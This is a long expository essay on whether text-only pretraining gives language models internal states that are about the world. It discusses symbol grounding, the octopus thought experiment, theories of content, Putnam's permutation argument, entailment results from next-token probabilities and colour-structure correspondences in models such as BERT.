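# Whether pretraining on text connects language models to the world

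## What it means to ask whether text training gives a model meaning

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In a first stage called pretraining, developers train the model only to make these predictions, using a vast body of human writing. Much of that writing describes things in the world, such as the populations of cities, the symptoms of illnesses and the results of elections. A pretrained model can produce new sentences on the same subjects, which readers easily understand. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything in the model is itself about cities or illnesses, or whether readers supply all of the meaning. The disagreement began with the rule-based AI programs of the 1980s, but it now depends partly on how prediction training works.

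### Pretraining on one sentence

Suppose the sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" occurs in the training text. A tokenizer, which is a separate small program, first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It usually gives each common word one token but splits rarer words, and not always where a linguist would. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. For simplicity, assume the Warsaw sentence has six tokens, one per word.

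Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position using information from earlier positions, so the vector at "of" comes to depend on "Warsaw" and "capital" too. The patterns of activation along the way are the model's internal states. From the final vector at "of", the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. At the start of training, the network's parameters are random and its predictions are no better than chance. Later in training, it might give "Poland" a probability of 0.25.

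The training program measures how good the predictions were with a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The loss is a sum over all the tokens in the text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 for "Poland" adds about 1.39 to the loss, while 0.9 adds only 0.11 and 0.01 adds 4.61. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so lowering the loss makes the actual text more probable. For each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms vectors), the program calculates whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process on more text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives corpora of 4, 9 and 36 trillion tokens for three small open models.

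*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses single sentences to illustrate what a model can learn from text. A sentence that mentions roses, dahlias and peonies and ends in "flowers" contains the information that all three are flowers. Another contains the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But a model that often encounters "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men because of writers' habits.

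For a given opening, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each token follows that opening in the training data (*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, 2026). If 97 documents in 100 continued "Warsaw is the capital of" with "Poland" and three with some mistake, the model would minimise its loss by giving the mistakes a probability of 3 per cent. The formula for the loss contains no reference to Warsaw or Poland themselves. A real network has too few weights to store separate frequencies for every opening, so it has to find regularities that serve many openings at once. Much of the dispute is about whether those regularities include anything about the world beyond the text.

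A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, so if the text is a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. Most people use models that have also had post-training, in which developers fine-tune the base model on example instructions with good responses and on human comparisons of better and worse answers. Developers sometimes also reward the model for success at tasks whose results a program can check.

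The boundary between the stages is not always clear. Many developers finish pretraining with a phase called mid-training, which uses a different selection of text. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the objective in this phase is still next-token prediction, so it counts as pretraining here. One of the three models in *Large language models and the entropy of English* is harder to classify. Its developers used the outputs of two larger models as additional targets during pretraining, so part of its training signal came from other networks and not directly from human text.

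The distinction matters because post-training can involve people ranking answers by accuracy, which means comparing them with what those people believe the facts are. The loss above includes no such comparison. If post-trained models had states about the world, that would not show that those states came from text prediction.

There is some evidence, though, that base models already contain much of what their post-trained versions use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared open base models with their post-trained versions on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a property off another model's internal states, recovered the truth of the statements almost perfectly from every model. Several base models' answers nevertheless did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected those answers. The correction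 came mostly from how the model used the information at later positions in the prompt, but the representation of the statement in the lower layers also contributed, strongly in one of the four models that Laubrock traced. The base model is therefore a reasonable place to look, but recovering a property with a probe does not by itself show that the internal state is about that property.

### The dictionary and the octopus

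Early AI programs stored symbols and rearranged them by explicit rules that took into account only the symbols' shapes, not what they stood for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in such a program could mean anything except to the people who used it, and offered a comparison in two versions.

Harnad described two versions of learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. In the version he called difficult, you learn Chinese as a second language. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, and you never find out what any of them means. Harnad conceded that people who decipher ancient scripts and secret codes manage something very like this, but only because they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. In the other version, you have to learn Chinese as your first language from the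 same dictionary. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic program was in the same position. The relations among the symbols may be complete, and a reader of Chinese will find the entries full of meaning, but that meaning is "parasitic" on the meanings in the reader's head. Something other than more symbols would have to connect some of the symbols to things.

The comparison conflates two questions: whether the learner would know what the characters mean, and whether anything in the learner's head would be about horses or rivers. If you imagine being the learner, you obviously wouldn't know what the characters mean, but intuitions about that bafflement may not be a good guide to the second question.

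Bender and Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and start chatting regularly by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then O, who is lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

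O handles small talk well because it only requires coherent text. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how B's attempt went. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies all the meaning in the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who begs for a way to turn a couple of sticks into a weapon, but O cannot help.

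Bender and Koller concluded from the story that a system trained only on the form of language does not learn meaning, and that this lack will sooner or later show in what it writes. When they gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about catapults and bears, so the prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. The claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Its messages still seem, intuitively, to mean nothing apart from what A reads into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is wrong about language models, but they grant that good performance does not refute it.

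### Questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a base model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Someone who asks whether this means anything could have several things in mind.

The question of whether text training gives a model meaning can be about the model's internal states or about the words it produces. The content of a state or a sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing. One might ask whether some pattern of activation in the middle layers is about the city of Warsaw, or whether the word "Warsaw" on the screen refers to the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the two questions by claiming that if internal states have content and help to produce the output, the output gets its meaning from them. The questions can still have different answers, since the word might refer to Warsaw simply because generations of speakers have used it that way, whatever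 happens in the network.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. In their account, each language also pairs its expressions with conventional meanings, which stay the same across contexts and help listeners work out what a speaker intends. On this definition, a system learns meaning only if it learns to get from words to such intents or conventions. But a system with no intentions of its own and no grasp of anyone else's could still have an internal state that carries content about Warsaw. So even if their octopus argument is right about meaning in this sense, it leaves open whether a model's internal states carry content about the world.

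The word "intrinsic" also causes confusion. In this debate, meaning is intrinsic if it does not depend on an outside interpreter. When ants wandering over sand happen to trace a word, the word means something only to a passer-by. Intrinsic meaning can still depend on a system's surroundings and past. People disagree about which meanings qualify. For Harnad, the words in a book have no intrinsic meaning, because their meaning derives from meanings in heads. Coelho Mollo and Millière count the sentences people utter as intrinsically meaningful, although these too get their meaning from thoughts. Their usage allows meaning to be both derived and intrinsic, which makes it considerably easier for a language model's words to qualify. Harnad's comment on the phrase, in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), was "I don't really know what 'intrinsic meaning' means". Harnad asked instead whether a model's words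 mean anything *to* the model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a post for the Brains Blog, stress that a model could have internal states with content without understanding language or being conscious. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain, for example, respond to edges in the scene, and vision scientists routinely treat their activity as representing edges, but nobody supposes that such a neuron understands edges or has a mind. In *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes the connection between words and their referents from what it *feels like* to understand a sentence. Harnad holds that GPT-4 has neither, but a reader can disagree about the connection without having a view about the feeling.

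### Five things called grounding

Researchers often frame the issue as whether language models are "grounded", but they use the word for quite different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five such relations.

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with a thing or property in the world | The word "Paris", or a map of Paris, with the city |
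| Sensorimotor | The representation of a word with sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" with representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of the ball |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation with another's | A listener asks for a garbled remark again until both take it the same way |
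| Epistemic | An expression with information in a knowledge base | MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, searched a store of medical facts and rules to suggest a diagnosis |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that referential grounding is the central notion. A link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" connects two words but doesn't explain how either comes to be about people. An entry in a medical database is itself a representation, so its own meaning needs explaining. Two speakers can align their interpretations only if they already have interpretations. Linking "football" to a stored image of a ball doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a ball. Each explanation must eventually rely on a connection between a representation and a thing, and referential grounding is that connection, whatever it turns out to consist in. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an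 exception for words like "and", whose meaning may well consist entirely in the inferences they license.

The elimination is convincing for databases and definitions, less so for the senses. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, and it involved more than images. He proposed that a system learns to pick out horses by the features that reliably distinguish them in its sensory input, and that a purely causal connection runs from the animal through the senses to a change inside the system. Names for such categories can then be used to define further words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a striped horse, could identify a zebra on first meeting one. *Vector Grounding?* estimates that about a thousand words connected directly in this way would be enough to reach the rest of a dictionary through definitions. This is already a theory of how words refer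 to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can fairly object that the causal connection is what secures reference in this theory, and that a connection might secure it without passing through the system's own senses. Harnad denies this, and much of the argument about text-trained models is over who is right.

Cojocariu (2026) raises a more radical objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepting the list of five but denying that a representation could be grounded on its own. On this view, a cat stalking a mouse is already connected to it without words. A child is likewise connected to cats by encountering them before learning the word "cat", and reference consists in coordinating such experience with the word's public use. If that is correct, a base model does not refer, because text transmits the public use of words but not the encounters. But the proposal assumes that reference requires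 encounters, so anyone who doubts that it always does will want a further argument.

### Why content requires the possibility of error

A theory of content has to explain what a state's referential grounding consists in, and it cannot assume meaning in the explanation. Correlation is the obvious starting point, but it is far too weak a condition by itself, since every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges in much the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière, following a widespread view in the philosophy of cognitive science, add that the system must exploit the information, meaning that it must use the state because of the information the state carries.

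Even exploited information is not enough for meaning, because it can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a model processes the name of a capital city, such as Warsaw or Canberra, and helps it answer questions about capitals. The state also becomes active for "Sydney", which many people wrongly believe to be the capital of Australia. Intuitively, the state misrepresents Sydney as a capital. But if its content is just whatever reliably activates it, then the content is "a capital city or Sydney", which is true of Sydney. A theory that defines content this way can't count any consistent error as an error.

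The problem is the same for brains. In the Kanizsa illusion, three notched discs seem to mark out a bright triangle, and edge-detecting neurons become active where the page has no edge. Vision scientists call this an error, which presupposes that the activity was supposed to match something other than what caused it. A theory of representation has to account for misrepresentation, because a state that could not be wrong would not represent things as being one way rather than another. The most influential theories in this field, known as teleosemantics, derive the standard for correct representation from a history of selection or learning.

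Pretraining has a standard of correctness, since the loss scores every prediction against the token that comes next in the text. If a document reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that put nearly all its probability on "Sydney" gets almost no loss, and one that put it on "Canberra" gets a high loss. Across a whole corpus the true continuation will usually be the more frequent one, so accuracy about the text and accuracy about the world tend to go together. They are still different, and a theory of meaning has to say whether the text or the world, if either, determines whether an internal state is accurate.

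Whether text training connects a model to the world therefore depends on two questions. The first, about connection, is whether there is a route from things such as Warsaw, through what people wrote about them, to particular states in the model, and whether it is specific enough to make a state about Warsaw and not something else. The second, about correctness, is whether anything in the training makes such a state right or wrong according to the facts about Warsaw, and not merely according to which token comes next. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's article, requires a positive answer to both. A system can easily meet one condition without meeting the other. Smoke is connected to fire, but smoke from a stage machine is not a mistake. A program that predicted the digits of a random sequence would have a strict standard of success but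 nothing outside the sequence to be right about.

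## What text carries about the world and what it leaves open

### From a fuel sample to a model's weights

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, but most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Suppose a technician measures a fuel sample and finds 4 per cent. The technician puts the figure in a report, a journalist uses the report for an article, and a student who has read the article writes an essay. A company later adds the article and the essay to its training corpus. Pretraining then adjusts the weights so that the network gives "4" a higher probability after the words "enriched to about". If reactors needed fuel at 10 per cent, the technician would have measured a different figure, people would have written about that figure instead, and the weights would have ended up slightly different.

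So there is a causal route from uranium to the weights, and because of it the model carries information about uranium in a technical sense. A state s carries information about a fact F if F is more probable given s than it is otherwise:

P(F | s) > P(F)

Coelho Mollo and Millière also require the correlation to have a causal origin, which rules out coincidences. Under this definition, a model's weights carry information about lasting facts, such as the usual enrichment of reactor fuel, while a temporary pattern of activation can carry information about whatever the current text describes. For example, if a state becomes active when the model processes a news report of a reactor shutting down, then a reactor is more likely to have shut down when that state is active.

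The arrangement of words carries information, just as the choice of words does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that writers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things next to each other. Writers also often express a condition with a subordinate clause, as in "If you study hard, you will pass the exam". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that form and meaning are much harder to separate than Bender and Koller assumed. This is a fair reply to the idea that a system trained on form receives nothing but form. But a statistical trace of the order of events is still only information, which is not enough for meaning.

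If a model's weights depend on reactors only through the text, they may carry less information about reactors than the text does, but they can't carry more. This follows from the data processing inequality. The text depends on reactors mostly through what writers believe, so a common mistake about reactors will pass into the weights along with the facts. The same internal state may therefore carry information about uranium, instrument readings, writers' beliefs and word frequencies. The state is causally connected to all of these, so a theory of content has to add something that makes it about uranium rather than one of the others.

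### Learning from other people's words

Most people have never handled enriched uranium and know of it from news reports and school lessons, yet their thoughts are about uranium rather than the reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this example to argue that words can still refer when they reach us through a long chain of other people. They say the same of "democracy" and "university", which people learn from social practice and not by touching a document or a building. In their view, a language model is one more link in this chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that if books and lectures can pass on reference to people who have never met the things described, then text cannot be a collection of meaningless marks. On this account, any reference in a model would still be derivative, because it would depend on reference that speakers had already established.

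People bring a lot to what they are told, which weakens the comparison. Someone who reads that uranium is a heavy metal has lifted heavy things and touched metal. In Harnad's dictionary analogy, this reader is learning a second language. A base model learns everything from testimony, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this is a substantial difference from the biological case. The uranium example shows that a person can have one concept, or many, without direct contact with the thing, but not that a system could acquire all of its concepts that way.

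In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) imagines Papageno, who comes closer to complete dependence on other people's words, having grown up in a bare room with only a radio, a telephone, and books and newspapers without pictures. Lyre thinks that Papageno is in essentially the same position as a language model, and that both have "indirect causal grounding" because the people whose words reach them have interacted with the world. In later versions of the story, Papageno gets pictures, then live perception, and finally a body that can act on things outside. Lyre concludes that grounding comes in degrees.

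Even the first Papageno's thoughts about rain seem to be about something. But this Papageno can presumably see the walls, feel hunger and hear a voice on the telephone, so he could connect a fair number of words directly with things. If Harnad is right, those words may be enough for him to learn the others through definitions. The intuition that his words refer may depend on these direct connections, and if it does, it doesn't carry over to a base model.

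### Words without their referents

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a difficulty for the proposal that a causal route connects a model's internal states to the world. On this proposal, an internal state correlates with the word "coconut", and the word correlates with coconuts because people tend to use it when a coconut is nearby. But people also write about things that are absent, past, future, abstract, fictional or merely possible, and some of what they write is false. Williams calls this a significant hurdle for the proposal, but does not attempt a full assessment.

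For single words the objection seems right. People write "reactor" at their desks, and the word hardly changes the probability that there is a reactor in the vicinity. Whole sentences are another matter. Suppose a certain reactor is shut on 2 days in 100. On a day when it is shut, there is a probability of 0.5 that someone writes "The reactor is shut". On other days the probability is 0.01, because of old reports, thrillers, plans and mistakes. Given that someone has written the sentence today, the probability that the reactor is shut is

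(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The sentence is false on nearly half of the days it appears. Even so, its appearance raises the probability of a shutdown from 2 per cent to about 51 per cent. Fiction and error reduce the information in text, but they would remove all of it only if people were just as likely to write a sentence when it was false as when it was true. A model can also use the surrounding text, which differs in many ways between news reports and thrillers.

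Some subjects have no causal route to text. Sherlock Holmes never existed, the election of 2060 has not happened, and the number seven does not cause anything. People can still think about all three, presumably by combining ideas they acquired in other ways. Williams's objection does not rule out a model doing the same if it has suitable ideas to combine.

False sentences are a bigger problem for correlation. "Uranium is lighter than water" is about uranium, although it is no evidence that uranium is light. Text is evidence about the world because it raises the probability of facts, but this doesn't explain why a particular false sentence is about one thing rather than another. Causal theories of reference, which Lyre traces to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, instead connect the present use of a word to a thing through a chain of earlier uses, however rarely the word and the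 thing occur together. Such a chain can remain intact even if the word appears in a great deal of fiction. The objection therefore counts more against correlation as the source of content than against causal connection in general.

### Three objects and six interpretations

Suppose, then, that text has causes in the world and carries information about them. One can still ask how much the words themselves determine, considered only as a pattern. Imagine a world that contains a coin, a key and a matchbox. The coin is metal and round, the key is metal but not round, and the matchbox is neither. The inhabitants call the three objects A, B and C. Using only these names, the two properties and the word "not", they can write six simple true sentences:

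- A is metal.
- A is round.
- B is metal.
- B is not round.
- C is not metal.
- C is not round.

Now change what the words refer to. Move each name along by one object, and move the properties along with them:

| Word | What the inhabitants mean | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A | the coin | the key |
| B | the key | the matchbox |
| C | the matchbox | the coin |
| metal | the coin and the key | the key and the matchbox |
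| round | the coin | the key |

All six sentences remain true. "A is round" is now about the key, and is true because "round" now applies to the key. "C is not round" is now about the coin, and is true because "round" no longer applies to the coin, even though the coin is in fact round. Three names can be assigned to three objects in six ways, and the sentences stay true under each one if the property words are reassigned to match.

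This kind of reinterpretation works for any number of objects. Let π be a function that assigns each object a replacement from among the same objects, using each object exactly once. On the new interpretation, a name for object a refers to π(a), and a word for property F applies to the replacements of the things that are F. Then π(a) has the new property exactly when a has the old one, so "a is F" keeps its truth value. The same holds for relations, if one replaces both members of each pair, and for sentences such as "Exactly two things are metal". With ten objects there are 3,628,800 such interpretations. Adding more true sentences does not rule out any of them, because every true sentence remains true under each one.

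The text is the same string of words under all of these interpretations. If a developer trained two models on it with the same starting weights and settings, one in a world where people used the first interpretation and one in a world where they used the second, the losses and final weights would be identical. The weights alone therefore could not determine whether a state is about the coin or the key.

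Putnam used this kind of permutation against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is the way it is independently of our theories. In the version given in *The Model Theoretic Argument*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, "cat" might apply to cherries while everything we say about cats stays true. Putnam thought realism implied that nobody knows whether they are talking about cats or cherries, and he rejected realism because he found this absurd.

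### Whether structure or causes can fix the interpretation

Models trained on text contain elaborate patterns of relations among their internal states, and some researchers hope that these patterns are enough to determine what the states are about. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a difficulty for this kind of hope in 1928, when he objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) summarises his objection as the risk that a purely structural description amounts only to a claim about how many things there are.

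Suppose three vectors in a model are ordered first, second and third, and someone claims that a coin, a key and a matchbox stand in some relation with the same pattern. This would be true of any three objects, because one can list the pairs (coin, key), (key, matchbox) and (coin, matchbox) and call the list a relation. To make a substantive claim, one has to specify the relation independently, for example by predicting that the order of the vectors matches the order of the objects by weight.

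*Cosmology as Representation* responds to Newman similarly, by tying structure to the differences that empirical data can detect. Williams notes that a correspondence between two structures is easy to find for much the same reason, and also requires that the system exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task.

A different reply is that a rich structure has few symmetries. In the small world, if "metal" and "round" keep their ordinary meanings and only the names are reassigned, just one assignment makes the six sentences true, because each object has a different combination of the two properties. If the key were a wooden pencil, the second and third objects would both be non-metal and non-round, and one could swap their names without making any sentence false. A relation such as "heavier than" would usually distinguish them again. The real world contains so many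 properties and relations that, with all of them fixed, there may be no way to swap Warsaw with another city.

However, this reply assumes that the property words already have meanings. The philosopher David Lewis made the point in *Putnam's Paradox*. If the words of a language already have fairly definite reference, they can help fix what new words refer to, a few at a time. This method fails when we try to fix the reference of every word at once. This contrast is very close to the one between Harnad's two dictionaries.

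Lewis responded by proposing that some properties are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for reference. The things "metal" picks out are really alike, unlike those picked out by "either a key or a matchbox". If Lewis is right, a large body of text and the natural divisions in the world might together leave very few acceptable interpretations. That would help language models as much as people, but it would help less with words like "university" or "mortgage", because social practice determines what they apply to.

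Most people's first response to the permutation is probably that the inhabitants were looking at the coin when they wrote "A is round", so the causal link selects the interpretation. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "A refers to whatever causes people to use it" to the text, we can reinterpret "refers" and "causes" along with everything else, and the sentence will be true under every permutation.

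A common reply is that causation itself determines reference, whether or not anyone has written a theory of it, and that the proposal was never to add a sentence. This seems right to me as far as it goes.

 A sentence about causation is open to reinterpretation, but the coin's effect on the writer is not a sentence.

Cojocariu makes an objection like Putnam's against Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that the causal relations and selection histories they appeal to are only more concepts about grounding, stated in language, and not grounding itself. The same reply applies. A theory of grounding can correctly identify what grounding consists of without itself grounding anything, just as a theory of digestion can correctly identify what happens in a stomach without digesting anything.

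If causes determine the interpretation, something outside the text determines it. Two models with identical weights could have states about different things because different things caused the writing they learned from, and examining the activations would not reveal the difference. A theorist therefore cannot establish reference from the pattern of words alone, though this is no objection to the causal view.

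### What a perfect learner could recover

A permutation changes what words refer to but preserves many relations among sentences, including entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. The computer scientist William Merrill and several groups of co-authors have investigated how much about entailment can be learned from text.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) begins with assertions in computer code. Programmers often write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" and usually expect them to pass, so code contains clues about which expressions have the same value. The paper considers an idealised learner that has many more such clues, because it can query an oracle about whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. After finitely many queries, the learner must produce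 a representation of each expression. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal in that context.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner can determine from text which expressions have the same meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. In a language of sums, "2+2" and "4" get the same position. That position would not change if the interpretation permuted the numbers, so it doesn't tie the expressions to the number four. The theorem therefore covers sameness of meaning but not reference.

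Their negative theorem concerns a family of small programming languages in which an expression's value can depend on its context. Each program checks whether a number n is less than a constant M, which differs from language to language and may be infinite. Suppose the learner queries the oracle on various values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle always returns that "n is less than M" has the same value as "True". These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001, so the learner will represent the two languages the same way, even though "n is less than M" is true in the first and false in the second when n is 1,001. The same problem arises for any finite set of queries, because a finite M can always be larger than every n the learner has tried.

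This standard is strict because it allows no errors in any of infinitely many contexts. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder, partly because the meaning of words like "that" can depend on the speaker's surroundings. The result refutes the idea that enough assertions must always reveal meaning, but it gives little reason to expect any particular failure in a model trained on English.

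Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more favourable result by making assumptions about why people write what they do. They treated the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. Their ideal model assigns every text its exact probability.

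In the simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, and x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, where x is "John has at least two cats" and y is "John has at least one cat". Suppose John is equally likely to have one cat or two. If he has one, a speaker says y or stops at each step, with equal probability. If he has two, the speaker says x, says y or stops, again with equal probability. Then p(xy) and p(xx) are both 1/18, about 0.056, and because they are equal, x entails y. The value of p(yx) is also about 0.056, but p(yy) is about 0.181, so y does not entail x.

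Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, and the main theorem uses a more plausible model named after the philosopher Paul Grice. A Gricean speaker prefers texts that give the listener more information and cost less effort, and repeating what the listener already knows provides no information. Writing $ for the end of the text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Each side compares adding y with stopping. On the right, the speaker has just said y, so repeating it gives the listener no new information. If the left side equals the right, y adds nothing after x either, so x already implied it. According to a later erratum, the test can give a false positive when y nearly contradicts x.

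A corpus gives only estimates of these probabilities, and long sentences rarely occur twice. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require about 10^10 sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would require about 10^17. A model that generalises could need fewer. In an experiment with an artificial language of seven utterances and three possible situations, a simple model predicted each utterance from the previous two, and it distinguished entailed pairs from non-entailed ones better than raw counts did.

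They also proved, more generally, that if differences in a semantic relation always affect the probabilities of texts, then those probabilities determine the relation. But this theorem gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no computable one. Neither theorem overcomes the permutation argument. If we permute the possible situations, every set that was inside another stays inside it, so an ideal model could represent entailment perfectly while the text left open which situations the sentences described.

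### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the Gricean test on real models, including GPT-2 and several sizes of Llama. Some of the models were base models and others had had post-training. The researchers took pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment and computed a score from each model's probabilities:

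log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, entailed pairs should score close to zero and other pairs should generally score higher. The score distinguished the two groups much better than chance, though far from perfectly, on all the broad collections of sentences. To the researchers' surprise, however, entailed pairs scored higher than the others. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversed pattern more strongly. In one base model, Pythia-12b, the pattern grew stronger during pretraining, rising sharply at around a billion tokens.

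Sentences that differed in "and" and "or" followed the original theory rather than the reversed pattern, and those involving numbers mostly did too. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the four log probabilities and the human labels, without showing it the sentences. On the whole, it learned weights with the reversed signs. The results are good evidence that text prediction makes models sensitive to relations between the meanings of sentences. But the researchers needed human labels to learn how to interpret the score, because the theory had predicted the wrong direction.

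They suspected that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. To check, they searched runs of six consecutive sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources for cases in which the first five entailed the sixth. Using two classifiers and a manual check, they found proportions ranging from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. On a conservative estimate, Gricean speakers would do this at most once in about 22,000 sentences. Many of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and others were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer described at length how watery and salty the oysters were, then added "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

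Merrill and colleagues considered whether the reversal arises because people repeat things in case the listener missed them the first time, but a version of the test that corrected for this still came out reversed. They preferred the explanation that a good argument makes its conclusion easier to take in, so writers often add a conclusion the reader could already have inferred. This could produce the reversal, but it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledged that the models might misestimate the probabilities. Transformers, the type of network these models use, tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate how often a sentence follows itself. In that case the reversal would come from the networks rather than from how people write.

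## Colour, place and other relations mirrored inside language models

Text reflects relations between the things people write about, as well as entailments between sentences. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and Paris is nearer to London than to Tokyo. If a model's internal states were related to each other in the same pattern, that match might connect them to colours and cities without the model needing senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that pretraining puts the vectors of words with similar contexts close together, so their positions, unlike the symbols of early AI programs, are not arbitrary. Lyre goes further and takes the development of "world models" inside language models as the strongest argument that language models are grounded.

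### Three colours and three vectors

A structural correspondence is a mapping between two sets of items that preserves a pattern of relations among them. Suppose a model produces one vector for each of three colour words, with these invented distances:

| Pair | Distance between the colours | Distance between the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 40 | 2 |
| red and blue | 120 | 5 |
| orange and blue | 140 | 6 |

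The colour distances measure how different two colours look to people, and the vector distances measure differences in activation, but both put the pairs of colours in the same order. Of the six ways to assign the vectors to the colours, only mapping each colour to the vector for its name preserves the relation "closer together than". Swapping the vectors for red and blue, for example, would give the two most similar colours the two most distant vectors. The match is substantive by Newman's standard because measurements of human vision specify the relation among the colours independently of the model.

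Real correspondences are partial. A common measure of their strength is Kendall's tau, which takes two pairs at a time and checks whether both scales put them in the same order:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

All three comparisons in the table agree, so τ is 1. If the vectors for orange and blue were only 4.5 apart, one comparison would disagree and τ would fall to 1/3. When the two sets of distances are unrelated, τ is near zero.

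Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this measure to real models. They took their colour distances from CIELAB, a colour space with one coordinate for lightness, one for red against green and one for blue against yellow. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, Abdou and colleagues averaged the positions of the chips that people had given that name. They then converted each distance d into a similarity:

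s = exp(−0.001 d²)

Colours 10 units apart have a similarity of about 0.90, colours 50 apart have 0.08, and colours 100 apart have almost 0. The formula reflects the idea that once two colours look entirely different, more distance doesn't make them look any less alike.

The researchers made a vector for each colour word by putting it into the same 366 simple sentences, about skirts, fans and other objects that come in many colours, and averaging the activations. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn from text by filling in masked words or spotting replaced ones rather than by predicting the next token. In BERT's best layer τ was 0.24, meaning about 62 per cent of the comparisons agreed, against 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant. Violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender, pink and orange in both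 CIELAB and BERT, but the order within such clusters did not consistently match.

They also trained a linear map from the vectors to the colour coordinates and tested it on chips left out of the training. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map trained on shuffled colours.

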